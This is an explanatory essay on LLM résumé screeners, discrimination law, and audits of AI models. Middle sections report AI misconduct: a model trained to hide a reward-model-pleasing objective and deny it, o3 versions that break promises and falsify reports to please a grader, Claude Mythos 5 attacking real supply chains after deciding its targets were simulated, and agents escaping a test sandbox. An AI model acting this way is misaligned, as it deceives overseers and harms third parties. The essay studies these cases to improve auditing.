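To a lawyer, dialect is a proxy for race. A hiring model could favour a résumé labelled "Black" but mark down a cover letter with features of African American English. An audit that changed only the labels would find an advantage for Black applicants, and might miss those the model rejected because of how they wrote.

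### Which preferences are unlawful

Title VII protects white people and men as well as Black people and women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that claimants from majority groups do not need extra evidence to prove discrimination. An employer who chooses a Black woman over an equally qualified white man because of her race or sex commits disparate treatment, as does an employer who chooses the man because of his race or sex.

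Some affirmative action plans are an exception. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers, under a temporary plan to correct a conspicuous racial imbalance in skilled jobs. A preference that a language model picked up in training, and that nobody at the company chose, would not be such a plan.

The four-fifths rule would not flag these preferences. If women win 53 of 100 contests and men win 47, the impact ratio for men is 0.89, which is above the rule's 0.8 cutoff. But disparate treatment claims have no such threshold, so a man who could prove that he lost a job because of his sex would not have to show that men generally fared badly.

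Proving intent would be harder. A model can respond to race without the employer knowing, and in *Mobley* the court held that knowing a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. An employer who keeps using a model after learning that it responds to race itself is in a weaker position, because it knows it is relying on a racial preference as well as producing an unequal result. In Europe, direct discrimination does not require a motive, so the employer's ignorance would be less of a defence.

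The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) gives people without disabilities no right to sue because an employer favoured someone with a disability. Using the models that preferred disabled candidates would therefore not violate the Act, but using those that penalised disabled candidates might.

### Why an employer cannot simply adjust the scores

If an employer subtracted the measured advantage for women, 0.119, from every woman's score, women and men with the same qualifications would score equally well on average. But Title VII bans adjusting test scores by sex, even to reverse an earlier bias. A court would have to decide whether a language model's score counts as a test, and an employer would be unwise to assume that it doesn't. The adjustment would also be wrong for many individual women, since the advantage was larger in well-paid occupations and smaller for women without work experience.

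An employer also takes a legal risk by discarding a model's rankings, as New Haven did when it threw out promotion test results in *Ricci*. The employer has a better argument if it discards the rankings because the model used race, since it is objecting to the method and not to who ranked highest. If it knows only that one group did worse, its position looks more like New Haven's.

The safer time to act is before anyone applies. The Court in *Ricci* said that employers may consider, while designing a test, how to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. Three methods aim to make a model treat the same person the same way whatever their race or sex:

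- **Masking:** The employer removes names, labels and other clues. When Rozado removed the gender label but left the names, the share of women chosen fell only from 56.4% to 54.1%.
- **Internal editing:** Karvonen and Marks found directions in the models' internal activity that represented race and sex. They moved each candidate to the midpoint between the groups along these directions. Gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points, even when only a college suggested the candidate's race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.
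- **Retraining:** Demir and colleagues penalised the model if its answers for one group earned a different average reward from its answers for the other. They changed words such as "he" and "she" so that the reward model could score both sets under the same prompt. This slowed the growth of bias during training but did not stop it.

A training penalty that forces equal selection rates across groups, like the one pymetrics used, is easier to challenge because it directly changes the racial make-up of the people selected. The Justice Department objected to such changes in its June 2026 opinion.

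A developer that wants shorter answers has none of these problems. It can subtract points for length, look at the results, discard them and try a different penalty.

### Equal treatment and correcting disadvantage

People who favour equal treatment say that a rejected applicant is an individual and should not lose a job to make up for what others did or suffered. They can also point out that an auditor can check for equal treatment by changing the applicant's stated race, sex or disability and seeing whether the decision changes, whereas there is no agreed way to calculate how large a corrective preference should be.

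Their opponents reply that treating résumés equally can preserve the effects of earlier unequal treatment. If employers respond to Black applicants 32% less often, a Black applicant has to send about 147 applications to get as many responses as a white applicant gets from 100. Two people with the same work history may have had different opportunities, and the one who faced more obstacles may be more able.

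The aligned models behave partly as if they made that inference. Wang and colleagues found that the models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills. The researchers leave open whether the inference is accurate. Even if it were right on average, Title VII would not let an employer use race as evidence of ability.

The models give their largest advantage to women, whom human employers already slightly favour, and penalise disabled people, whom human employers penalise most, so they don't sensibly correct for human bias either. Changes to the prompt can also create or remove a preference. Both supporters and opponents of affirmative action would have good reason to reject this behaviour.

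The dispute matters more once a model stops using race and sex directly, because selection rates may still differ. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified for a job, and 20 of 100 in another. A test that passes 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups would pass 50 applicants from the first group and 32 from the second.

| | Qualified people who pass | Unqualified people who pass | Total who pass | Share of those passing who are qualified |
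|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 | 80% |
| Second group | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 | 50% |

The test makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but the impact ratio is 32 / 50 = 0.64, and people who pass are less likely to be qualified if they are in the second group. An employer could equalise the pass rates by lowering the cutoff for the second group, but it would then hold the two groups to different standards. No imperfect test can make all of these measures equal when the share of qualified people differs between the groups.

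Rozado recommends masking demographic information and still monitoring results by group. Supporters of correction could accept both steps, but would want further action if a gap between groups remained. Disparate-impact law falls between these positions, because the legality of a hiring practice that produces a gap depends on whether the practice is job-related and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

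### When equal treatment fails disabled applicants

Under disability law, treating everyone the same can be unlawful. The ADA requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for applicants and employees unless doing so would cause undue hardship. If an online test has a time limit and a blind applicant uses software that reads the questions aloud, the employer may have to give the applicant more time to meet the same standard.

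Training a model to ignore disability would remove the penalty that Wang and colleagues found, but the model would also ignore a disabled applicant's request for more time. Demir and colleagues recognise that some questions need different answers for different people, and they left such questions out of their main training. But they covered only race and sex, and nobody has shown that their method can identify the cases where a disability should affect the decision.

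The résumés in the hiring experiment were also unrealistic in how they disclosed disability. American employers generally may not ask about disabilities before making a job offer, so the résumés a screening model processes would rarely include a line that says "disabled". They are more likely to include a two-year gap for medical treatment or a volunteer role at a charity for deaf people.

The ADA forbids employers to use selection criteria that tend to screen out a person with a disability unless the criteria are job related and consistent with business necessity. If a model rejects an applicant because of an employment gap for cancer treatment, the applicant may therefore have a claim even without an impact ratio for disabled people as a group. This helps because disabilities differ so much that an average may not describe any of them. A model might treat wheelchair users fairly but reject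 most people with a history of psychosis, and a single score for "disabled" applicants could hide those rejections.

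## Résumé screeners that prefer their own writing

A hiring model's rating of a résumé can depend on the writing as well as the applicant. Many applicants now use a chatbot to write or polish their résumés, and many employers use one to read them. In one large experiment, most of the language models tested showed what researchers call self-preference: they preferred a summary they had written to the applicant's own, even though both described the same career. No law protects people for writing their own résumés, so a discrimination claim would depend on whether a protected group uses the favoured tool less often.

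### Two summaries of the same career

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) uses 2,245 résumés from the website LiveCareer that people in 24 occupations wrote before chatbots were common. The researchers removed the summary from each résumé and had nine language models each write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the text. They then gave each model its own summary and the original for the same person, in random order, and asked it to pick the stronger candidate.

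They measured self-preference as a gap:

self-preference = % of choices for the model's own summary − % for the human's

GPT-4o chose its own summary almost 99% of the time, a gap of 98 percentage points. Some of its summaries may have been better written, so the researchers used a regression to adjust for sentence length, word choice, tone and automatic measures of text quality. After this adjustment, six of the nine models had gaps of 67 to 82 points. A gap of 82 means the model would pick its own summary 91% of the time and an equally good human-written one 9% of the time.

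In a second version of the experiment, the models only polished the wording of the original summaries, with instructions not to add or remove any facts. The table shows the adjusted gaps in percentage points.

| Screening model | New summary | Polished summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 |
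| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 12 | 4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

### Were the models' summaries better?

The regression can adjust only for measured differences, and the new summaries differed from the originals in other ways. The human summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, while GPT-4o mini's ranged from 49 to 79. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the applicant wrote about having a friendly attitude and wanting a job in customer service. Most of the models' versions mentioned the applicant's degree and fluency in Twi, a Ghanaian language. Those versions would have given more information to a screener that saw only the summaries.

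The polished summaries are better evidence because they should contain the same facts as the originals. Their gaps were smaller but still large for the same six models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) similarly found that AI-polished prose was among the changes that most destabilised screening when the candidate's competence stayed the same.

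Xu and colleagues also paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 each chose their own summary over the human-written one even when the raters thought the human-written one was better. This test does not depend on the regression, but it used only 30 pairs for each model.

For an employer, a strong preference for either summary is a mistake, even if one reads better, because both describe the same person. Good writing might once have been a sign of ability, but it is a weaker sign when a chatbot does the writing. The quality of the summaries matters more for explaining the mistake. The model might overvalue polished prose, as many human recruiters do, but if it overvalues its own prose, the mistake needs a different explanation.

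### Self-recognition and its rivals

Xu and colleagues favour self-recognition, a model's ability to distinguish its own text from other text, as the explanation. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) proposed this link after finding that models better at recognising their own text also tended to prefer it more. Neither "self-recognition" nor "self-preference" implies that a model has a concept of itself, and a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

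Xu and colleagues call self-recognition "plausible", but their evidence for it is indirect. Larger models showed more self-preference, and earlier research had found that larger models are better at recognising their own text. Telling a model to ignore who wrote a summary reduced its self-preference.

If self-recognition were the main cause, models should also prefer their own summaries to those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own by 12 points over GPT-4o's and by 16 over LLaMA 3.3's. But GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own by 18 points, and LLaMA 3.3 had little preference either way. When the researchers used people's judgments of quality instead of the regression, none of the three showed significant self-preference against another model. Much of the models' preference for their own summaries over human ones may therefore be a preference for machine-written prose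 in general. Asking GPT-4o to choose between human summaries and DeepSeek-V3's could help test this.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) used a control of this kind on other tasks. It examined cases where a model had to judge between its own answer and a rival's better one. If the model gives its own wrong answer a 50% chance of being the better one, but gives a third model's wrong answer 45%, only five points are self-preference and the rest is poor judgment. Across 37,448 comparisons, poor judgment accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. Some models still favoured themselves. On a general knowledge test, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average chance of 62%, which was 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

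Other results conflict. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) tested a large, varied group of models and found no general self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text. The models showed no self-preference when the selections were unlabelled, but they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. Familiarity may also cause self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, and another model's writing may too.

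The best evidence against self-recognition in hiring comes from cover letters. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. The screeners tended to agree on which models wrote the best letters, and they most strongly rewarded similarity to the job advertisement. Measurable features of the text explained almost as much of the variation in scores as the identity of the writing model did, which leaves little for self-recognition to explain.

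Self-preference was also small when the screeners saw a candidate's CV along with the letter. The largest preference was 0.22 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none. The gaps in the experiment by Xu and colleagues might shrink too if the screeners saw whole résumés. But a model wrote every letter in the later study, so that study did not test the preference for machine writing over human writing, which was the larger effect in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

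### Ten summaries for four interviews

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in the 24 occupations. For each shortlist, they drew five people and pooled two summaries of each, the original and one written by the screening model. The model then picked four of the ten summaries. An unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average. The researchers report that, across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3, candidates who used the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and automotive work.

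These percentages may understate the effect. Xu and colleagues label them in their chart as the AI percentage minus the human percentage, and elsewhere they describe gaps in percentage points as "more likely". If 60% means that 80% of the shortlisted summaries came from the model and 20% from people, the model's summaries were four times as likely to be shortlisted, not 1.6 times as "60% more likely" would imply.

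The simulation assumed that half the applicants used the same model as the screener and the other half used none. If every applicant used the screener's model, nobody would gain an advantage from it, although their summaries would be harder to tell apart.

Pagan and colleagues found a smaller effect among applicants who all used AI. In the worst case, 25 stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model people can run free on a laptop, and 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, about 1.8 more stronger candidates lost their places to weaker ones than when both groups used Llama. Adding the letters displaced about two of the 25 stronger candidates even when everyone used the same model.

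### Two attempts at a fix

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce a model's preference for its own writing over human writing. First, they instructed the screener not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé, and to focus on the quality of the content. Second, they took a majority vote among the screener and two small models, LLaMA 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little or no self-preference.

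| Screening model | Original gap | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote cut the gap by at least 60% for all three models, while the instruction cut it by more than half only for LLaMA 3.3. But a vote can reduce bias by adding noise. Two coin tosses in place of the small models would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time. That would cut its gap from 82 to 41 points, but it would also overrule a quarter of its good decisions. The smallest model's choices were almost unrelated to the measured features of the summaries, so its vote may have been close to a coin toss. The researchers measured how much the bias fell, but not whether the panel could still pick the stronger of two different candidates.

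An alignment researcher would want that second measurement, and would also worry that applicants could exploit the evaluator by learning which model an employer uses and writing their résumés with the same one.

### When the choice of tool becomes a legal problem

A screener's preference for its own writing could have a disparate impact if one protected group uses the favoured tool less than another, but it is not disparate treatment.

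In this invented example, 80% of group A and 20% of group B write their résumés with the screener's own model. The screener shortlists 20% of the applicants who don't. The table treats "23% more likely" and "60% more likely" as relative increases over that 20% rate.

| | 23% advantage | 60% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist rate for users of the matching model | 24.6% | 32% |
| Shortlist rate for group A | 23.7% | 29.6% |
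| Shortlist rate for group B | 20.9% | 22.4% |
| Impact ratio for group B | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The screener passes the four-fifths rule with the smaller advantage and fails with the larger one. With these usage rates, the ratio falls below 0.8 once the advantage exceeds about 45%. The ratio also depends on how much usage differs between the groups. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B used the matching model, a 60% advantage would give a ratio of 0.91. But if users were four times as likely as non-users to make the shortlist, as the chart may imply, the same rates would give a ratio of 0.79.

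Real usage rates by group are harder to find. Xu and colleagues cite 2024 reports that nearly 45% of job seekers had used generative AI on their résumés and that 51% of companies used AI in recruitment, but they don't break these figures down by protected group or by model. Older applicants might use chatbots less, which would put them at a disadvantage. People who speak English as a second language might use them more, in which case an employer that penalised AI-written résumés could create a disparity by national origin.

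Pagan and colleagues expect people who cannot pay for AI tools to rely on small free models, whose letters scored worst. They point out that this group is poorer on average but does not correspond closely to any race, gender or nationality, and conclude that the bias "targets no legally protected group". But disparate-impact law does not require targeting. Although income is not a protected characteristic, Black applicants could have a claim if they were less likely to pay for the better tools.

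An audit could detect the disparity without knowing which tools applicants used, because it compares only groups' selection rates. Showing that the screener's preference for certain writing caused the disparity would be harder, since a résumé does not normally record which tool, if any, wrote it. To test this, an expert could rewrite the same résumés with several tools, run all the versions through the screener, and survey applicants about which tools they had used.

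The employer would then struggle to show that the preference was job related, because it favors one description of a person over another description of the same person. The claimant could also suggest easy alternatives, such as adding the instruction, hiding the summary or changing the screening model. When the screeners in the cover-letter study also saw CVs, the choice of writing tool affected Gemini 3.5 Flash's rankings less than half as much as DeepSeek V3.2's. *Mobley* raises the question of whether the claimant could also sue the vendor.

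Suppose two employers use the same screener, which gives a 60% advantage to résumés written with the matching model, and each gets 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. At both, 500 applicants use the matching model and 500 do not, and the screener shortlists 160 of those who use it and 100 of those who do not. If half of each group uses the model at the first employer, the impact ratio is 1, and the 500 applicants who did not use it have no discrimination claim. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B use it at the second employer, the ratio is 0.76, and applicants from group B may have a claim. The screener makes the same error at both employers and deprives the same number of people of an interview. At the second employer, a group A applicant who wrote her own résumé still has no claim, although she is at the same disadvantage as a group B applicant who wrote his.

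## Models that learn to please their evaluator

A job applicant who knows which model reads résumés can write to suit it. A language model can similarly learn to suit its grader, because training reinforces whatever habits score well. It may learn to do the work well or learn what the grader likes, and as long as both get the same score, no one can tell from its answers which it has learned. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to cater to reward models and to hide that it did so. Three of the four teams they asked to investigate the model discovered this. Later work found a similar tendency in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to have it.

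Companies can also game a discrimination test by trying many models and keeping one that happens to pass. A lawyer would ask whether anyone at the company intended to game the test. That question is harder to ask when the model itself learned to do so during training.

### A model with a planted objective

The Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks and colleagues, tested alignment audits, which check whether a model pursues aims or habits that its developers did not intend. When an ordinary audit finds nothing, it is unclear whether the model is fine or the auditors missed something. In an "auditing game", one team plants a fault and other teams look for it without knowing what it is, so the organisers can tell whether the auditors succeeded.

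Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. Both versions went through three stages:

1. The researchers trained the model on made-up documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to these, reward models like chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places, country names followed by the population in brackets, and answers that recommend films or urge people to vote.
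2. They trained the model to act on the biases in its answers, but left out all examples relevant to five of them.
3. They trained it not to reveal its objective under questioning. One of the 52 biases supplied a motive, since reward models supposedly give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

The five held-out biases test whether the model learned a general objective or just a list of habits. The documents described these five biases, but training never rewarded the model for acting on them. In the replication, the model still began acting on them more often. This suggests it had connected the habits it practised with what the documents said about reward models. The researchers also found a feature of the model's internal activity that appeared when the model quoted a population, recommended a film or urged people to vote, and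 again when it processed the documents about reward models.

### What the successful teams could see

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the difference in results to access. A team with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) and its training data found the objective, while the team that could only send the model messages through its programming interface did not.

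Asking the model about its goals did not work, because the third stage had trained it to deny them. Less direct approaches occasionally worked. When an auditor had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the results revealed something about reward-model biases. The rate was 11.4% when the auditor had it continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person. In the replication, both methods almost always failed.

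An auditor with the training data could search it for the documents about reward models, which nearly stated the model's unwanted aim outright. That makes the experiment weaker evidence about real audits, since a developer whose model picks up such an aim by accident will not have documents describing it. The experiment also used only one model and only one team without inside access, and that team might have failed for other reasons.

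Unlike people, AI agents can play the same game repeatedly without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended mainly on searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal activity. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

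### How reliably audits find a planted fault

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. Some of the models flatter users, some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some write code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models revealing it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses at the planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

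| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, with another AI writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a way of pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Extra tools could make the agent worse. The push towards honesty led models to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. The records of test conversations helped with some behaviours but distracted the agent from others. They helped it find models that defer to users who are wrong, the fault closest to that of the April 2025 ChatGPT update. The agent identified these models in 41 of 64 runs with the records and 17 with chat alone.

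How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as which tools the agent used. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, as in Anthropic's original game. The hardest had learned from sample conversations, followed by training that penalised confessions. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. Nobody knows which type a future model with an accidental fault would resemble.

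In AuditBench, tools that inspect a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that only send it text. This seems to contradict the 2025 result, but the AuditBench agents had no tool for searching the training data. The best text tool also needs more access than a public chatbot offers, because it removes the usual division between user and assistant turns.

These success rates do not account for false alarms, since every model had something to find and the agent was allowed to be wrong nine times out of ten. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team looked for models that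 deliberately underperform on tests, concluded that one team and ten models were too few to estimate how often such an audit would work.

### Access for a bias audit and for an alignment audit

To compare what different audits need, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how many queries each auditor could make, how large it was, and how much of the audited model's internal activity it could access.

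In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which is close to what a bias audit does. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals. In another task, access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer who reported the model's response to a different input in place of the real one. Access to one layer of internal activity was crucial for detecting lies by large language models, but access to more layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

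The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment, so the results may not carry over to commercial systems, though they fit the cases discussed so far. Bommasani and colleagues found the disparities at pymetrics from records of its recommendations, without examining how its models worked. An auditor looking for a concealed objective has less evidence, because the model's answers may look the same whether or not it has one.

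Outside investigators often get less access than they need. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, partly because tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo is preparing to do this work, so it has an interest in the proposal.

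### Grader-pleasing that nobody planted

Anthropic deliberately trained its model to cater to reward models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they changed the beliefs. They made two copies of each version and trained both on made-up documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared them:

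gap = rate of single quotes when the grader supposedly wants them − rate when the leadership supposedly wants them

A model that ignores both the grader's and the leadership's preferences has a gap of zero. A positive gap means it favours the grader's, and a negative gap means it favours the leadership's. The documents have to give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences, because a model that learned only that the grader likes single quotes might infer that everyone else does too. The researchers used documents to convey the preferences because a capable model might recognise a prompt that stated them as a test.

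They repeated this with two other choices of coding style, and with users and EU law in place of the leadership. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little during training.

They also ran a version about honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

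| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents gave the leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late version therefore usually broke its promise when the leadership supposedly wanted honesty but the grader did not. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

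This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the late version's behaviour. The evidence that training steadily increased the effect is good but less uniform, because the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. One check also raised doubts about the method, because a model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, not the measurement. Since these versions of o3 had no safety training, the results do not establish how OpenAI's released model would behave.

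Training a model to cheat on tests made it more reward-seeking in general. On a coding-style test, such training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

### When a model considers that it is being tested

If a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader wants, it matters whether it can tell that a grader is present. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), those tests indicate that AI systems are losing several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour. The monitors are typically other AI models that review a system's actions and written reasoning.

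A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. In its own audits, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 for cases where suspicion did affect behavior. It found signs connecting awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company did little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

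An invented example shows why the effect matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is a grader-pleaser. A grader-pleaser that does not suspect a test passes it 40% of the time, while a model with no such tendency always passes. If grader-pleasers never suspect the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is one from 20% to 9%. If they suspect it 95% of the time, and always pass when they do, a pass lowers the chance only to 19.5%, so the auditor learns almost nothing from the test.

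In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in reconstructions that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

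A language model's ability to recognise tests could also affect bias audits. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias when they gave models simple hiring prompts, but large gaps once they added realistic details about the company. The models may have recognised the simple prompts as fairness tests, or the added details may themselves have changed the decisions. A pymetrics model, which only turned numbers from a game into a score, could not have recognised an audit.

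### Choosing a model because it passes

A fairness test can give a misleading pass even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that most prediction problems have many models that work equally well, some of which produce less disparity than others. Searching for one of these is good practice, and disparate-impact law encourages it through its inquiry into less discriminatory alternatives. But the search can also find a model that looks fair only on the data used to test it.

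In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this discrimination hacking, after "p-hacking", in which a researcher keeps analysing data until something looks statistically significant. They trained four kinds of model on mortgage records from Boston, using a method meant to equalise predicted approvals for men and women. They did this ten times, each time randomly splitting the records into training and test sets. The table shows the gap in approval rates between the sexes, both on average and in the split most favourable to logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

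| Model | Average gap | Gap in the chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair of the four on average. But a developer who reported only the chosen division could present it as the fairest, with 93% accuracy, about the same as the others.

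The result can also fail to hold in new places. In a second experiment, the researchers trained and tested the models on one county, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The random forest looked fairest in the first county, but the support vector machine was fairer in the more rural area.

The same arithmetic applies when a chatbot optimises a flawed reward. Suppose ten hiring models all have a true impact ratio of 0.75, and each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten results will be about 0.83 on average, which passes the four-fifths rule. Even when employers comply with New York City's audit requirement, the audit covers the tool in use, not the models its vendor tried and rejected.

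Developers can also choose which fairness measures to report instead of choosing a different model. *Fairness Hacking (2023)* describes firms that report the measures their system passes and suppress the ones it fails.

American courts already require people who claim discrimination to show, with solid statistics, that a disparity is substantial, unlikely to be chance, and caused by the practice they are challenging. Black, Gillis and Hall argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should face comparable scrutiny. They want firms to test fairness on several samples, report the uncertainty, record every analysis they run, and commit to a testing method in advance. They also suggest that a regulator could test models on a population the developer has not seen. This resembles holding back five biases from training. Developers can still end up fitting their models to a hidden test, so the regulator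 would have to keep changing it.

### Does a model's gaming count as intent?

Selecting a model that passes by luck can be deliberate or careless. A vendor that wants to keep women out of a job might pick a screening model because its bias will not appear in the audit. That is disparate treatment, and the vendor's messages and test records might prove it. A second vendor might know about the bias but only want to avoid the cost of a better model. Under *Mobley*, that knowledge alone would not amount to intent. An engineer who never thought to try another sample did not intend to discriminate. A disparate-impact claim could reach all three.

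A model might also learn in training to behave well whenever an application looks like part of an audit, without anyone having selected it for its test results. Its conduct would then resemble intentional conduct in one respect. To establish why an employer rejected a woman, a court may ask whether the employer would have decided differently if she had been a man. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test on o3 by changing its beliefs about the grader, and its behaviour changed too. In some of its written reasoning, o3 discussed what the grader would reward before it broke the promise.

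Employment discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents, and a model is neither, so a court would have to find the intent in a person or a company. Pursuing a high score also differs from rejecting someone because of a protected characteristic. The two could coincide if a model selected men because it had learned that its grader preferred them. A shopkeeper who refuses to hire Black staff in order to please prejudiced customers still rejects them because of their race. By the same reasoning, sex would be the basis of the model's decisions, though an American claimant, unlike a European one, would still have to connect those decisions to someone's intent.

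The company's legal position would depend largely on what it knew. Anthropic's researchers intended their model to hide its objective and wrote the documents that taught it what to hide. OpenAI's staff had no such plan for o3, but a developer that has read the results can no longer claim not to know about the risk. If it keeps citing test results that it has reason to think its model gamed, the company itself is making a misleading statement. The developer also chose the grader, the tests and the release date, so a lawyer looking for intent would start with its records of those decisions.

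## Discrimination and misalignment in one assessment under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) puts both senses of "bias" on one list. Its Safety and Security chapter names ten "propensities" of AI models that can lead to serious harm, including "misalignment with human intent" and "discriminatory bias". Developers who follow the chapter must always assess the risk of people losing control of a model, which misalignment can cause, but they may decide that discrimination is not the kind of risk the chapter covers. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for hiring tools, most of which start in December 2027.

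### Who follows the Code

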